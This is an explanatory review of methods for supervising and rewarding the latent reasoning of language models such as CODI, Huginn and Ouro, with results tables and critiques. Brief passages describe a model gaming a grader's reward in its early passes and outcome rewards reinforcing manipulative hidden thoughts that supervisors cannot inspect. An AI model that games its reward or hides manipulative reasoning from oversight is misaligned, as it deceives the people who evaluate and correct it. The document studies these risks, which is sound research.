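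*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* found that CODI on Llama-3.2-1B still scored around 30% on GSM8K without any latent thoughts. A model trained to answer directly does about as well, so the thoughts probably account for most of CODI's accuracy above that level. Dilgren and Wiegreffe review an experiment on three-step problems in which CODI stored the first two intermediate results in its third and fifth latent tokens, and swapping activations between runs confirmed that CODI needed those results. This is fairly strong evidence that CODI carries out some steps in its vectors, although *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* cautions that the evidence for such a "scratchpad" comes largely from a single task.

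The pattern does not hold on longer problems. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tests CODI on chains of polynomial calculations, where each result feeds into the next. Dilgren and Wiegreffe review work on this task in which CODI encoded the intermediate results of short chains but not the middle results of longer ones. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) also cites evidence that CODI takes shortcut-like paths on longer chains.

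In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the developers of PMPS, replaced one latent thought at a time with zeros in CODI and Coconut models. In several of the models, this changed roughly 10% to 20% of GSM8K answers, and sometimes more. They also traced how a change to one step affected later ones. In written reasoning, each step mainly influenced the next, but in latent reasoning the influence often skipped steps. If one thought represented 750 planks and the next divided that number by 15, an error in the first should reach the answer through the second. The skipping suggests that the models often don't work this way, even when their thoughts decode to the right numbers in the right order.

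Direct tests of step-level targets give mixed results. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* added strong noise to the latent thoughts and found that CODI and Coconut kept more of their accuracy on GSM8K than methods with closer supervision, including SIM-CoT. Step targets therefore seem to make a model rely more on its latent thoughts for arithmetic. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) followed models through training and similarly found that they became less responsive to counterfactual changes when their reasoning became fully latent, and that supervising the latent positions step by step raised their responsiveness in later stages.

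On the logic problems of ProsQA, however, SIM-CoT's accuracy hardly changed when the researchers added noise to the latent thoughts or removed them. Its training had tied each vector to a written step, but the model didn't need the vectors to answer. Only CoLaR, which trains each vector to match the average representation of several consecutive tokens, depended on its thoughts in both tests. Without them, it got almost nothing right on GSM8K and did no better than guessing on ProsQA.

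## Huginn: grading a recurrent model's hidden states

Coconut, CODI and their successors start from an ordinary language model and use written solutions to teach it to reason in vectors. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces Huginn-3.5B, a model that computes this way from the start of its training. It has 3.5 billion parameters and learned to predict the next token on about 800 billion tokens of public text, much of it code and maths. Before producing each token, it applies the same block of layers to a hidden state many times.

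Each pass through the recurrent block can serve as a step, so a supervisor doesn't have to decide where steps begin and end. Researchers have tried rewarding the passes by decoding each one into text that another model grades, and by training a classifier directly on the hidden states.

### One block of layers, many passes

Huginn has a prelude of two layers, a core block of four and a coda of two. The prelude $P$ converts the text so far, $x$, into vectors $e$. The core block $R$ updates the hidden state $r$ times, and the coda $C$ turns the last state into probabilities $p$ for the next token:

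$$e=P(x),\qquad s_0\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),\qquad s_i=R(e,s_{i-1}),\qquad p=C(s_r)$$

With 32 passes, the text goes through the equivalent of 132 layers, although the model has only eight. The starting state $s_0$ is random noise, and Geiping and colleagues compare the loop to an algorithm that starts from a random guess and keeps improving it. Such an algorithm needs the problem as input in every round, so the core block receives $e$ on every pass. They designed the loop so that the state would settle in the same place regardless of the starting noise, a property known as path independence.

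Huginn runs the loop again for each new token. In the tree problem, it might make 32 passes to choose "750", add that to the text, and start from fresh noise for the next token. Coconut's vectors replace written steps, but Huginn can write out a solution and also make 32 passes for each token.

During training, the number of passes varied at random around an average of 32. The loss covered only the token predicted after the last pass, so earlier passes had no targets of their own. Because any pass could be the last, the coda had to learn to decode states from many depths. It can therefore still produce words when the loop stops early.

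The finished model relies on its loop to solve GSM8K problems. With worked examples in the prompt, it solves none with one pass per token and 34.8% with 32. In an earlier, failed training run, the model learned to ignore the incoming hidden state and predicted text equally well with one pass or 32, so rewarding its separate passes would have been pointless.

### LSRL: grading each pass as text

Ren (2025), in *LSRL*, argues that Huginn benefits too little from its extra passes because its training rewards only the final result. Ren's method, Latent-State Supervised Reinforcement Learning, runs Huginn with eight passes per token and decodes the state after each pass into text. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, then gives each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for quality and one for progress since the previous text.

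Ren rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 within each group of eight solutions to the same problem. If $q_k$ and $p_k$ are the rescaled quality and progress scores for pass $k$, and $c$ is 1 when the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, the total reward is

$$R = 0.7\,c + 0.3\sum_{k=1}^{8}0.99^{\,k-1}\,\frac{q_k+p_k}{2}$$

Ren calls this weighting outcome-dominant, but under the published formula the sum can reach about 7.7. The passes can therefore contribute up to 2.3 to the reward, more than three times what a right answer contributes.

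LSRL scores every pass but adds the scores together and, like outcome-only GRPO, gives the whole solution a single advantage. Swapping the quality of a solution's third and sixth passes would barely change its total. The scores affect which solutions training reinforces, but they don't direct credit to particular passes, even though Ren gave that as the reason for using them. DeepSeekMath's process-supervised version of GRPO does keep the step scores separate.

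Ren trained small add-on matrices in the core block, amounting to 0.17% of Huginn's parameters, on 500 GSM8K problems.

| Model | Passes | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 8 | 13.49% | 5.61% | 24.07% |
| Outcome reward only | 8 | 14.54% | 6.32% | 24.62% |
| Outcome and process reward (LSRL) | 8 | 17.76% | 6.94% | 26.13% |
| Without this training | 32 | 24.87% | 11.24% | 27.97% |

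On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, adding the process reward produced about 42 more correct answers than the outcome reward alone. The outcome reward alone added about 14, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. LSRL closed a little over a third of the gap to the 32-pass model, which needs four times the computation. When Ren repeated the training with four passes, accuracy hardly changed. It was 8.36% before training, 8.01% with the outcome reward and 8.59% with both rewards. Ren suggests that the states after so few passes contain too little reasoning to grade.

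Part of the eight-pass gain could come from answer formatting. The 24.87% in the last row matches a figure that Geiping and colleagues published for a strict scoring rule, which accepts an answer only in the expected format. The same model scored 38.13% under a more flexible rule. If Ren used the strict rule throughout, LSRL could have gained points by teaching Huginn the expected format.

### Eight drafts of the tree problem

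Ren's published example is the tree problem. Before training, the passage decoded from Huginn's first pass is filler about "basic concepts". The second garbles the question, and the third gives 30 × 30 as 150. The last reaches 750 planks but then has John selling 750 tables, and ends with a profit of $2.

After training, the first passage correctly gives 750 planks but then adds an irrelevant mention of 300 seconds. The second describes the total cost of the trees as "an astronomically large number". In the third, each plank sells for $300, which is the price of a table, so the profit comes out as $222,000. The eighth correctly gives 750 planks, 50 tables, $15,000 in revenue and $12,000 in profit. Ren left out the fourth through seventh passages.

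Ren thinks the grader let some of these faults through. It gives one score to a whole paragraph, so a few words of nonsense barely change the score. It also sometimes overrates arithmetic that mixes up units, as in the $222,000 answer. Ren says this lets the model "game" the reward in its early passes, and warns that the model might also learn phrasing that the grader happens to score highly.

The scoring rules add to the problem. Ren gives the grader the correct answer and tells it to base the progress score largely on whether each passage reaches that answer. The progress score is therefore mostly an outcome check on each passage, whereas the quality score is fully a judged label. A correct passage after an incorrect one gets 1.7 to 2.0 for progress, and an incorrect passage after a correct one gets 0 to 0.3. When both are incorrect, the second gets 0.7 to 1.2, so the $222,000 passage would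 get about half marks even from a grader that identified its error exactly.

A passage for pass 3 seems to be the solution Huginn writes when the loop stops at three passes. Ren's instructions to the grader describe the passages in much the same way, as a series of solutions by a student AI at increasing "reasoning depths". A passage can't be a transcript of a single state, because the coda predicts only one token from the state at one position. To write a paragraph, the model has to add that token to the text, compute new states for the next token and repeat.

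On this reading, LSRL grades eight complete drafts, each written with a little more computation per token than the last, and rewards Huginn for writing good drafts with little computation. This is a sensible training goal, and it may explain the gain in accuracy, because every pass uses the same weights. But the drafts aren't steps in one line of reasoning, because the core block passes on a hidden state and doesn't receive the decoded text of earlier drafts. The change from $222,000 in the third draft to $12,000 in the eighth therefore doesn't show that Huginn found its mistake and corrected it.

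### What decoding can show

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for stepwise reasoning in Huginn's passes before anyone had trained them with a grader. They decoded the same hidden states in two ways. The logit lens converts a state directly into a score for each token in the vocabulary, while the coda lens first sends the state through Huginn's coda.

The logit lens and the coda lens can give completely different words. For a state at the end of a pass on an arithmetic question, the logit lens produced "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. For a state one layer into a pass, the logit lens gave mostly numbers, and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Ren decoded with the coda, which is the better choice at the end of a pass because the coda normally reads the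 state there. But the coda's two layers do their own computing, so sensible output doesn't prove that the state already held the information in that form.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether Huginn works out intermediate results before the final answer. They used 67 questions that it answered correctly, such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the passes worked step by step, the 6 should become likely before the 7. On average, both became likely together in the first few passes, and the final answer ranked higher from early on. In most examples the order briefly switched around the sixth pass, which the researchers couldn't explain. They concluded that they had little evidence of a latent chain of thought, though their tools might have missed subtler reasoning.

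The classifier method's developers decoded a few similar questions with the coda, and one example looks more like step-by-step computation. For (3 × 2) + 1, the top token was 6 at two intermediate points and 7 at the end. For (8 − 2) + 2, which Huginn got wrong, the top token became 6 and stayed there, as if the model had stopped after the subtraction. These hand-picked cases are weaker evidence than the average over 67 questions, but they suggest that Huginn may sometimes compute in stages.

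For problems as long as the tree problem, Huginn relies mainly on written reasoning. When Lu and colleagues told it to give only the answer to GSM8K problems, it solved 3.1% with four passes, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. When it could write out its working, it solved 24.87% by the strict rule. Ren describes LSRL as removing the chain of thought when the model runs, yet the trained model's final output on the tree problem is a solution in four written steps, which an ordinary text PRM could grade.

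Research on conventional language models gives another reason to be careful with decoded states. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds the concepts in a hidden state that the model is ready to put into words. It measures an activation's average causal effect on later outputs across many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues argue that these concepts form a privileged set, available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most of the model's processing stays inaccessible. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache add in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the set lies within a band of intermediate layers.

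If Huginn is similar, even a perfect decoder would show a grader only the reportable part of each pass. The Jacobian lens has a firmer basis than reading off likely tokens, because it starts from the activation's effect on the output. But it averages over many contexts, so it shows what a state tends to make a model say rather than what the model did with that state in a particular problem.

So the drafts in LSRL are best seen as a product of training, and there is no good evidence that they report the computation behind the answer. Ren similarly attributes their fluency to the grader, which scores human-style working higher, so the states evolve towards it. Ren reports no test of whether altering the state after an early pass changes the final answer to match.

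### A classifier for hidden states

Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, avoid decoding altogether. They sampled five solutions to each training problem, starting from different noise each time, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. For MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with few training problems, they sampled 50. They then trained a small separate network to predict the label from the hidden states of all 32 passes.

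Du and colleagues count a series of latent thoughts as correct if it leads to a right answer, even if the thoughts contain a mistake. Their classifier is therefore an outcome reward model (ORM) that reads hidden states instead of text. They acknowledge that its signal covers only correctness and might miss qualities such as safety and helpfulness.

To answer a new question, Huginn produces 20 solutions, and the classifier gives each a score $r_i$. Latent Thinking Optimization (LTO) picks one of the 20 at random and accepts it with probability

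$$\phi_i=\exp\!\left(\frac{r_i-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest of the scores. If it rejects the solution, it draws again. Suppose there are three solutions with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.37 and 0.002, so LTO ends up with the first solution about 73% of the time and the second about 27%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the rule becomes best-of-N. Du and colleagues prefer the softer version because the top score from an imperfect classifier may be a mistake.

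LTO changes none of Huginn's weights, so it can't help when all 20 solutions are wrong. Du and colleagues prove that its accuracy is at most $\sqrt{4\epsilon/\beta}$ below what it would be with a perfect classifier, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in any score. This guarantee is weak, so the case for the method has to come from the experiments. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an error of 0.025 is enough to raise the limit to 1, which any accuracy would satisfy.

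The table gives the classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. SVAMP contains simple maths word problems, and CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Dataset | AUC | One solution | Majority vote | LTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
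| SVAMP | 0.987 | 51.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 0.884 | 32.6% | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| MBPP | 0.807 | 27.8% | 28.8% | 29.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.671 | 50.0% | 50.4% | 51.7% |

These GSM8K accuracies can't be compared with Ren's, because the two papers may score answers by different rules. In Du and colleagues' comparison, LTO also beat choosing by Huginn's confidence in its answer, a method that reached 34.2% on GSM8K. The classifier evidently uses information that the output probabilities alone don't provide.

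### Good thinking and easy problems

SVAMP has by far the highest AUC in the table but a much smaller gain than GSM8K, because Huginn's samples for a given SVAMP problem are nearly always all correct or all wrong. Out of 1,000 test problems, it got 486 right in every sample and 454 wrong in every sample, leaving only 60 with a mixture. A classifier that sorted problems perfectly into these three groups, but couldn't tell one attempt at a problem from another, would have an AUC of about 0.998. The near-perfect AUC could therefore come from recognising which problems are easy, and is no evidence that the classifier can recognise good thinking.

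The accuracy figures are better evidence, since choosing among solutions can only help on the mixed problems. A randomly chosen solution gets about 31 of the 60 right, and LTO got about 53 in the run that produced these counts. With 16 passes instead of 32, 136 problems were mixed. A random choice gets about 66 of them right, and LTO got about 123. The classifier can clearly tell right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem, though the evidence comes from a small part of the test set.

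Extra passes reduced the variety, from 136 mixed problems to 60. Du and colleagues suggest that this may be a form of overthinking. Path independence is a simpler explanation, since Geiping and colleagues built Huginn to reach the same state from any starting noise, and more passes give it more time to get there. Path independence makes the loop stable, but it also leaves a grader with less to choose from. On GSM8K, LTO reached 43.4% with 16 passes and 37.8% with 32 in the same set of runs.

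The classifier could tell attempts apart without detecting good thinking in the passes, because its input also carries information about the written answer. For each pass, that input is the average of the hidden states across all the tokens Huginn generated. When Huginn computes the fiftieth token, the prelude has processed the previous 49. If those tokens include "750 / 15 = 45", the later hidden states may reflect the mistake, and the classifier could detect it there.

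When Du and colleagues gave the classifier only the first ten tokens of each GSM8K solution, its AUC dropped from 0.884 to 0.742. With only the last ten, it was 0.863. Ten tokens seldom get far into a solution, so the lower figure may largely reflect how hard the problem looks, with the rest of the signal appearing as Huginn writes the solution. Du and colleagues also report that the classifier does well when it sees only the first few passes, but it sees those passes at every token, including the ones that state the answer, so this doesn't show that the outcome is predictable early in the reasoning.

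Huginn almost certainly wrote out its reasoning in these tests. It took an average of 39.5 seconds to answer a GSM8K problem and 6.0 seconds for SVAMP, and its accuracy was far above the roughly 5% that Lu and colleagues measured when they suppressed written reasoning. An ORM applied to the text would therefore have been an obvious comparison. Du and colleagues left out trained text verifiers, saying they might not apply to latent reasoning, so it is unknown whether the hidden states gave their classifier any information that wasn't in the text.

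The same method works on models without a loop. Du and colleagues treated the successive layers of ordinary language models as successive thoughts, and their classifiers had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.87 on GSM8K, close to Huginn's. LTO raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 22.3% to 38.9%, compared with 27.5% for majority voting. A classifier trained on CommonsenseQA also helped Huginn with maths. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that good latent thinking shares features across subjects, but a general signal of confidence, or of familiarity with the question, would transfer in the same way.

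Altering the states is a stronger test than scoring them. In *Latent Reward Steering*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a similar reward model on two models that reason in text, again using only the correctness of the final answer. They then pushed the hidden states in the direction that raised the predicted reward. Doing this at every token lowered the smaller model's accuracy on five of six benchmarks, but doing it only where the predicted reward or the model's confidence was low improved both models on all six. This suggests that the scores contain information a model can use, but that a higher score doesn't reliably mean a better state.

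### The disagreement with Coconut

Du and colleagues conclude that correct and incorrect latent thoughts are "highly distinguishable", while Wang and colleagues, working with Coconut at about the same time, concluded that they look almost alike. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the most striking figures for Huginn come from SVAMP and the Coconut study used GSM8K. But LTO's gain of 5.9 points on GSM8K is well above the 2.3 points from the best PRM for Coconut.

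Coconut's PRM had to predict whether the reasoning would succeed from at most six vectors of 768 numbers each, all computed before the answer began. Huginn's classifier was given 32 states of 5,280 numbers each, averaged over a complete written solution, and only had to recognise whether the reasoning had succeeded, which is usually easier than predicting it.

The training data also differed. Wang and colleagues kept one path for each distinct answer, an average of 1.32 paths per problem. A problem that Coconut always answered the same way therefore contributed one example, but it would have contributed five in Du and colleagues' Huginn study. The Huginn data thus gave more weight to consistently easy or consistently hard problems, where recognising the problem is enough to grade the answer.

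Du and colleagues' pictures of the hidden states are less affected by difficulty, since each compares 100 attempts at the same problem. Correct attempts bunch together and incorrect ones spread out. However, the states include the answer tokens, and all correct answers to a maths problem give the same number, while wrong answers can differ. Some bunching would therefore appear even if the thinking behind the correct answers had nothing in common. Their other measurements, such as entropy and effective rank, pool all the problems and depend partly on the answer's length in tokens.

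There may also be a real difference between the models. Huginn has nearly 30 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 version of Coconut, and it learned its hidden states from a huge range of text rather than one set of school problems. Its developers also trained the coda to read states from many depths, which should help keep information in a consistent form across passes.

The Huginn study improves on the Coconut work by showing that a grader of latent thoughts doesn't have to be a copy of the model it grades. Wang and colleagues had to build their reward models from Coconut itself, whereas Du and colleagues trained a separate two-layer network to grade Huginn's states. Training it for GSM8K took less than an hour on one GPU, but the network still learned only from final answers.

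To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to compare attempts at the same problem using only the model's hidden states from before the answer begins. Neither group reports that comparison for Huginn.

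## Crediting latent thoughts by the answers they lead to

Du and colleagues' classifier chose among Huginn's finished solutions but did not change the model. Three methods from 2026 instead train the latent steps using final answers, without decoding the steps or having anyone judge them.

### RLTT: a reward for every loop

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, two looped models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters. Like Huginn, Ouro runs the same layers repeatedly before it produces each token, normally four times. Its output layer can convert the hidden state after any of these loops into probabilities for the next token. Ouro's developers found that reinforcement learning added little to what the models had already learned from worked solutions.

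Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, blame the training objective. GRPO raises or lowers the probability that the last loop gives to each token. The earlier loops change too, since the gradient passes back through them, but the reward reaches them only through the last one. Reward Latent Thought Trajectories (RLTT) applies the reward to every loop's prediction. For an answer $y$ with advantage $\hat{A}$, training tries to increase

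$$\frac{\hat{A}}{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\omega_t\,\log P^{(t)}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})$$

where $P^{(t)}$ is the prediction after loop $t$, $T$ is the number of loops, and the weights $\omega_t$ add up to 1. GRPO's version would keep only the term for the last loop. Both versions also penalise drift from a frozen copy of the model.

Suppose Ouro has written "750 / 15 =" in a correct solution to the tree problem, and its four loops give "50" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The direct push on a token's score is proportional to one minus its probability, so GRPO pushes by 0.1 at the last loop. With equal weights, RLTT pushes by 0.2, 0.125, 0.05 and 0.025 at the four loops. The first loop gets the largest push because it gave "50" the lowest probability, and the model learns to give "50" a high probability in earlier loops.

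Despite the paper's title, the reward depends only on the final answer. Every loop gets the same advantage and is trained towards whatever token the model wrote after the last loop. If the first loop favoured "50" but the last changed it to "45", and the solution later recovered from this error, RLTT would train all four loops towards "45".

### How much RLTT helps

Williams and Tureci trained Ouro on MATH problems with each method, using eight sampled answers per problem. BeyondAIME is another set of hard competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

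| Model | Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | BeyondAIME | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | None added | 73.2% | 16.7% | 4.0% | 90.7% | 12.1% |
| Ouro 1.4B | GRPO | 77.4% | 16.7% | 6.0% | 91.7% | 14.7% |
| Ouro 1.4B | RLTT | 81.2% | 26.7% | 12.0% | 90.3% | 26.8% |
| Ouro 2.6B | None added | 75.6% | 13.3% | 5.0% | 93.6% | 18.7% |
| Ouro 2.6B | GRPO | 79.0% | 16.7% | 6.0% | 93.9% | 19.7% |
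| Ouro 2.6B | RLTT | 86.0% | 33.3% | 16.0% | 94.0% | 38.4% |

RLTT did better than GRPO in every comparison except GSM8K with the smaller model. The larger model solved ten AIME problems with RLTT and five with GRPO. The AIME has only 30 problems, but RLTT still did better when the researchers repeated the test with ten random seeds.

Much of the gain comes from finishing within the token limit. The model trained with RLTT learned to write shorter solutions, although nothing in the reward favoured brevity. On MATH-500, RLTT's lead over GRPO with the 2.6B model was 36 points at a limit of 1,024 tokens and 9 points at 4,096. Williams and Tureci acknowledge that on the hardest benchmarks the GRPO model often ran out of tokens before reaching a solution. The 9-point lead is still substantial, but the AIME scores partly measure how concisely each model writes.

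Williams and Tureci offer a proof that RLTT favours shorter answers. The proof assumes that every extra token adds a penalty for uncertainty, and that this penalty is at least as large under RLTT as under the other training objective. Neither objective explicitly includes such a penalty.

The later loops still improved the RLTT model's accuracy, although training every loop towards the same token could have made them redundant. On MATH-500, the model scored 37.4% with one loop, 81.2% with two and 86.0% with four. With two loops, it also beat the GRPO model with four, which scored 71.6% in the same test.

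The choice of weights hardly mattered for maths. Williams and Tureci tried equal weights, weights that grow with each loop, and weights taken from Ouro's estimate of when to stop looping, and MATH-500 accuracy stayed between 85.0% and 86.8%. This makes RLTT easy to use, but it also suggests that the gain doesn't come from identifying which loops helped. RLTT had mixed effects on how consistent the gradients were across sampled answers. Consistency rose on AIME 2024 and BeyondAIME, didn't change significantly on MATH-500, and fell on GSM8K.

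RLTT needs little extra arithmetic, because Ouro computes every loop anyway, but it has to keep each loop's log-probabilities in memory. Williams and Tureci had to halve the number of tokens each GPU processed at once, to 8,192, and take more small steps to compensate. The run still took 10% less time than GRPO because the answers were shorter.

### When a thought has no probability

RLTT can use ordinary reinforcement learning because Ouro samples a token after its last loop, and training can make that token more or less probable. A latent thought in Coconut or CODI has no probability to adjust, since the model computes the vector from the question and the earlier vectors instead of sampling it. Dropout makes the vectors vary between attempts, but there is no practical formula for the probability of a particular vector of 768 numbers.

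You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, use an approximation. Their method, Surrogate Latent Policy Optimization (SLPO), computes each latent step four times with different dropout. It then treats the results as samples from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $h$ is the vector that the model used in its attempt and $d$ is the vector's length, the approximate log-probability is

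$$\log\tilde{\pi}(h)=-\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{\lVert h-\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Suppose one of the numbers in a vector averages 1.0 over the four runs but was 1.2 in the attempt. Training moves the average towards 1.2 if the attempt beat the others on the same problem, and away from 1.2 if it did worse. Every vector in the attempt receives the same advantage, so SLPO doesn't distinguish a useful thought from a useless one.

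SLPO also adds a small network that decides after each thought whether to stop, with a limit of 12 thoughts instead of the usual six. The researchers applied SLPO to Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, and tested each of the four resulting models on three sets of school maths problems. The share of problems with at least one right answer in eight attempts rose in all 12 cases, by up to 12.07 percentage points.

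Single-attempt accuracy improved much less. On GSM8K, CODI with Llama-3.2-1B went from 55.22% to 55.27%, or about one more problem. CODI with GPT-2 gained half a percentage point and used an average of 11.83 thoughts, almost the maximum. SLPO shows that reinforcement learning on hidden vectors is feasible, but so far it has improved the variety of a model's attempts more than the accuracy of its best guess.

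*GTS* avoids the approximation by sampling noise from a normal distribution and adding it to each thought. A small network predicts the distribution's mean and spread, so the probability of any sample can be calculated exactly. Training changes only that network and leaves the model's own reasoning unchanged.

### Latent Thought Credit: several answers per thought

SLPO scores a thought by a single answer, which may be right or wrong by luck. *Latent Thought Credit* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the effect of luck by sampling several answers after the same thought. Each latent thought is a sequence of blended words. At each step, the model adds random noise to its scores for the whole vocabulary, converts them into weights, and feeds the weighted mixture of word embeddings back in. The noise provides the random choice that reinforcement learning needs.

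For each problem, Latent Thought Credit (LTC) samples $K$ thoughts, freezes the context after each one, and samples $M$ answers from there. LTC estimates a thought's value as the mean reward of its answers, which amounts to applying Math-Shepherd's soft label to a whole latent thought instead of a line of text. It compares the values of the $K$ thoughts to get an advantage for each thought, and compares all $KM$ rewards to get an advantage for each answer. A good thought can therefore gain credit even when one of its answers is wrong.

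Suppose two thoughts lead to the right answer 75% and 25% of the time. With one answer from each, the worse thought ranks higher only if its answer is right and the other's is wrong, which happens 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the time. They tie 37.5% of the time, when both answers are right or both are wrong. With four answers from each, the chance of a wrong ranking falls to about 2.7% and of a tie to about 8.7%. The benefit is much smaller when the thoughts are close in quality. If they lead to the right answer 60% and 50% of the time, four answers from each still give the wrong ranking about 26% of the time and a tie another 26%.

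LTC also has a matching loss, which trains the model to reproduce the blended words of thoughts that earned high values. The main experiments used two thoughts and four answers per thought. With two thoughts, normalisation makes their advantages equal and opposite whenever their values differ, so a small difference in value counts as much as a large one. The weights in the matching loss always add up to 1, so under the published formula the loss still pulls the model towards both thoughts equally when every answer to a problem is wrong. Zhao and colleagues suspect that similar ties between thoughts make strong matching less useful on GSM8K.

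### LTC's results

Zhao and colleagues compared LTC with ordinary GRPO, with GRPO-MA, which applies the same multiple-answer idea to written thoughts, and with HRPO, an earlier latent-reasoning method. With Qwen2.5-3B, LTC scored 84.46% on GSM8K, compared with 83.32% for HRPO, 83.24% for GRPO-MA and 82.71% for GRPO. Its lead over GRPO-MA is about 16 of 1,319 problems, which could be due to chance, but LTC also came first on the other four tests, which is some evidence that it is better. The 84.46% may also be slightly inflated, because the same figure appears in a comparison that uses each run's best checkpoint.

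The 7B results vary more by task. MMLU-STEM and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests, mostly of science.

| Qwen2.5-7B trained with | GSM8K | MATH | MATH-500 | MMLU-STEM | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 88.17% | 61.80% | 62.60% | 68.70% | 61.09% |
| GRPO-MA | 87.65% | 63.22% | 62.20% | 69.17% | 75.85% |
| HRPO | 88.55% | 67.40% | 65.20% | 65.27% | 84.00% |
| LTC | 89.15% | 67.22% | 67.60% | 70.10% | 82.50% |

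LTC has the highest average but scores lower than HRPO on MATH and ARC-Challenge. Much of its average lead over GRPO comes from ARC-Challenge, where GRPO scored only 61.09%. The smaller 3B model trained with GRPO scored 81.83% on the same test. A larger model should not do 20 points worse, so something probably went wrong in the larger model's run.

LTC seems to need both an estimate of which thought is better and a direct way of making the model repeat that thought. In the ablations, the 3B model scored 81.35% on GSM8K without the matching loss, lower than with plain GRPO, and 81.55% without separate advantages for thoughts and answers.

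Zhao and colleagues also checked how well LTC ranks real thoughts. They froze four thoughts for each of 256 GSM8K problems and used 32 further answers per thought as the reference. Their error score counts a reversed pair as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so random guessing would score 0.5. With four answers per thought, the error was 0.315 before training and 0.445 afterwards. The example with success rates of 75% and 25% would have an error of about 0.07.

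Ranking became harder because the thoughts became more alike in value. The standard deviation of their success rates on the same problem fell from about 16 percentage points to 7. By the end, choosing the wrong thought lowers the success rate only slightly, but the small differences also give LTC little training signal. Training may have made nearly all the thoughts good, or the answers may depend less on which thought precedes them. Swapping in thoughts from other problems could help distinguish these explanations, but Zhao and colleagues report no such test.

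### Success is all the signal measures

RLTT, SLPO and LTC can all help with credit assignment, and LTC does the most to distinguish a good thought from one followed by a correct answer only by luck. But all three reward a thought only for its results, as rollout labels do for text.

Suppose one latent thought works through the planks, tables and revenue in the tree problem, but the model sometimes gets the final subtraction wrong and reaches $12,000 only three times in four. Another thought recalls a memorised answer and succeeds every time. LTC would value the thoughts at 0.75 and 1, and train the model to reproduce the second. Sampling a thousand answers from each thought would only confirm this ranking, because their success rates differ.

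This matters less in maths than in settings where manipulation can earn a high reward, as with Uesato and colleagues' assistant trained on user satisfaction. There, LTC's matching loss would help the model repeat the manipulative thought.

With a written chain of thought, a supervisor could at least look for the manipulation afterwards. LTC's thoughts are mixtures of words with known weights, so someone could list the words with the largest weights at each step. That list would need the same causal checks as any decoded vector. Zhao and colleagues leave interpreting the thoughts to future work.

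Ouro gives a supervisor more to inspect, because it still writes out its solutions and an ordinary PRM could grade them, but RLTT shortens those solutions. In one published example, both versions of Ouro count the ways to colour eight regions in a ring with four colours. The RLTT version applies a formula, briefly confirms it and answers 6,564. The GRPO version gives the same answer after a long series of checks, including a hand count for four regions that first gives 108 and has to be corrected to match the formula's 84. The answer didn't require the extra text, but that text would have shown a supervisor how the model handles a contradiction. Both versions used the same number of loops per token, so the shorter solution doesn't show that RLTT moved the checking into the hidden states.

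### From small models to Astra

Published models trained from the start to reason in hidden states are small. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), an October study of eight such models, reports that the released ones have 1 to 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn has 3.5 billion. Ouro is smaller but was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. Researchers have added latent reasoning to somewhat larger existing language models, including the 8B model in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* and the 7B model in the LTC experiments.

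A much larger model may now use loops as well. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, which the company released that month. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that the report relied on an anonymous source and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it. He said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still treated the architecture as a rumour on 9 September. Astra is therefore a likely but unconfirmed case of a deployed frontier model with looped layers.

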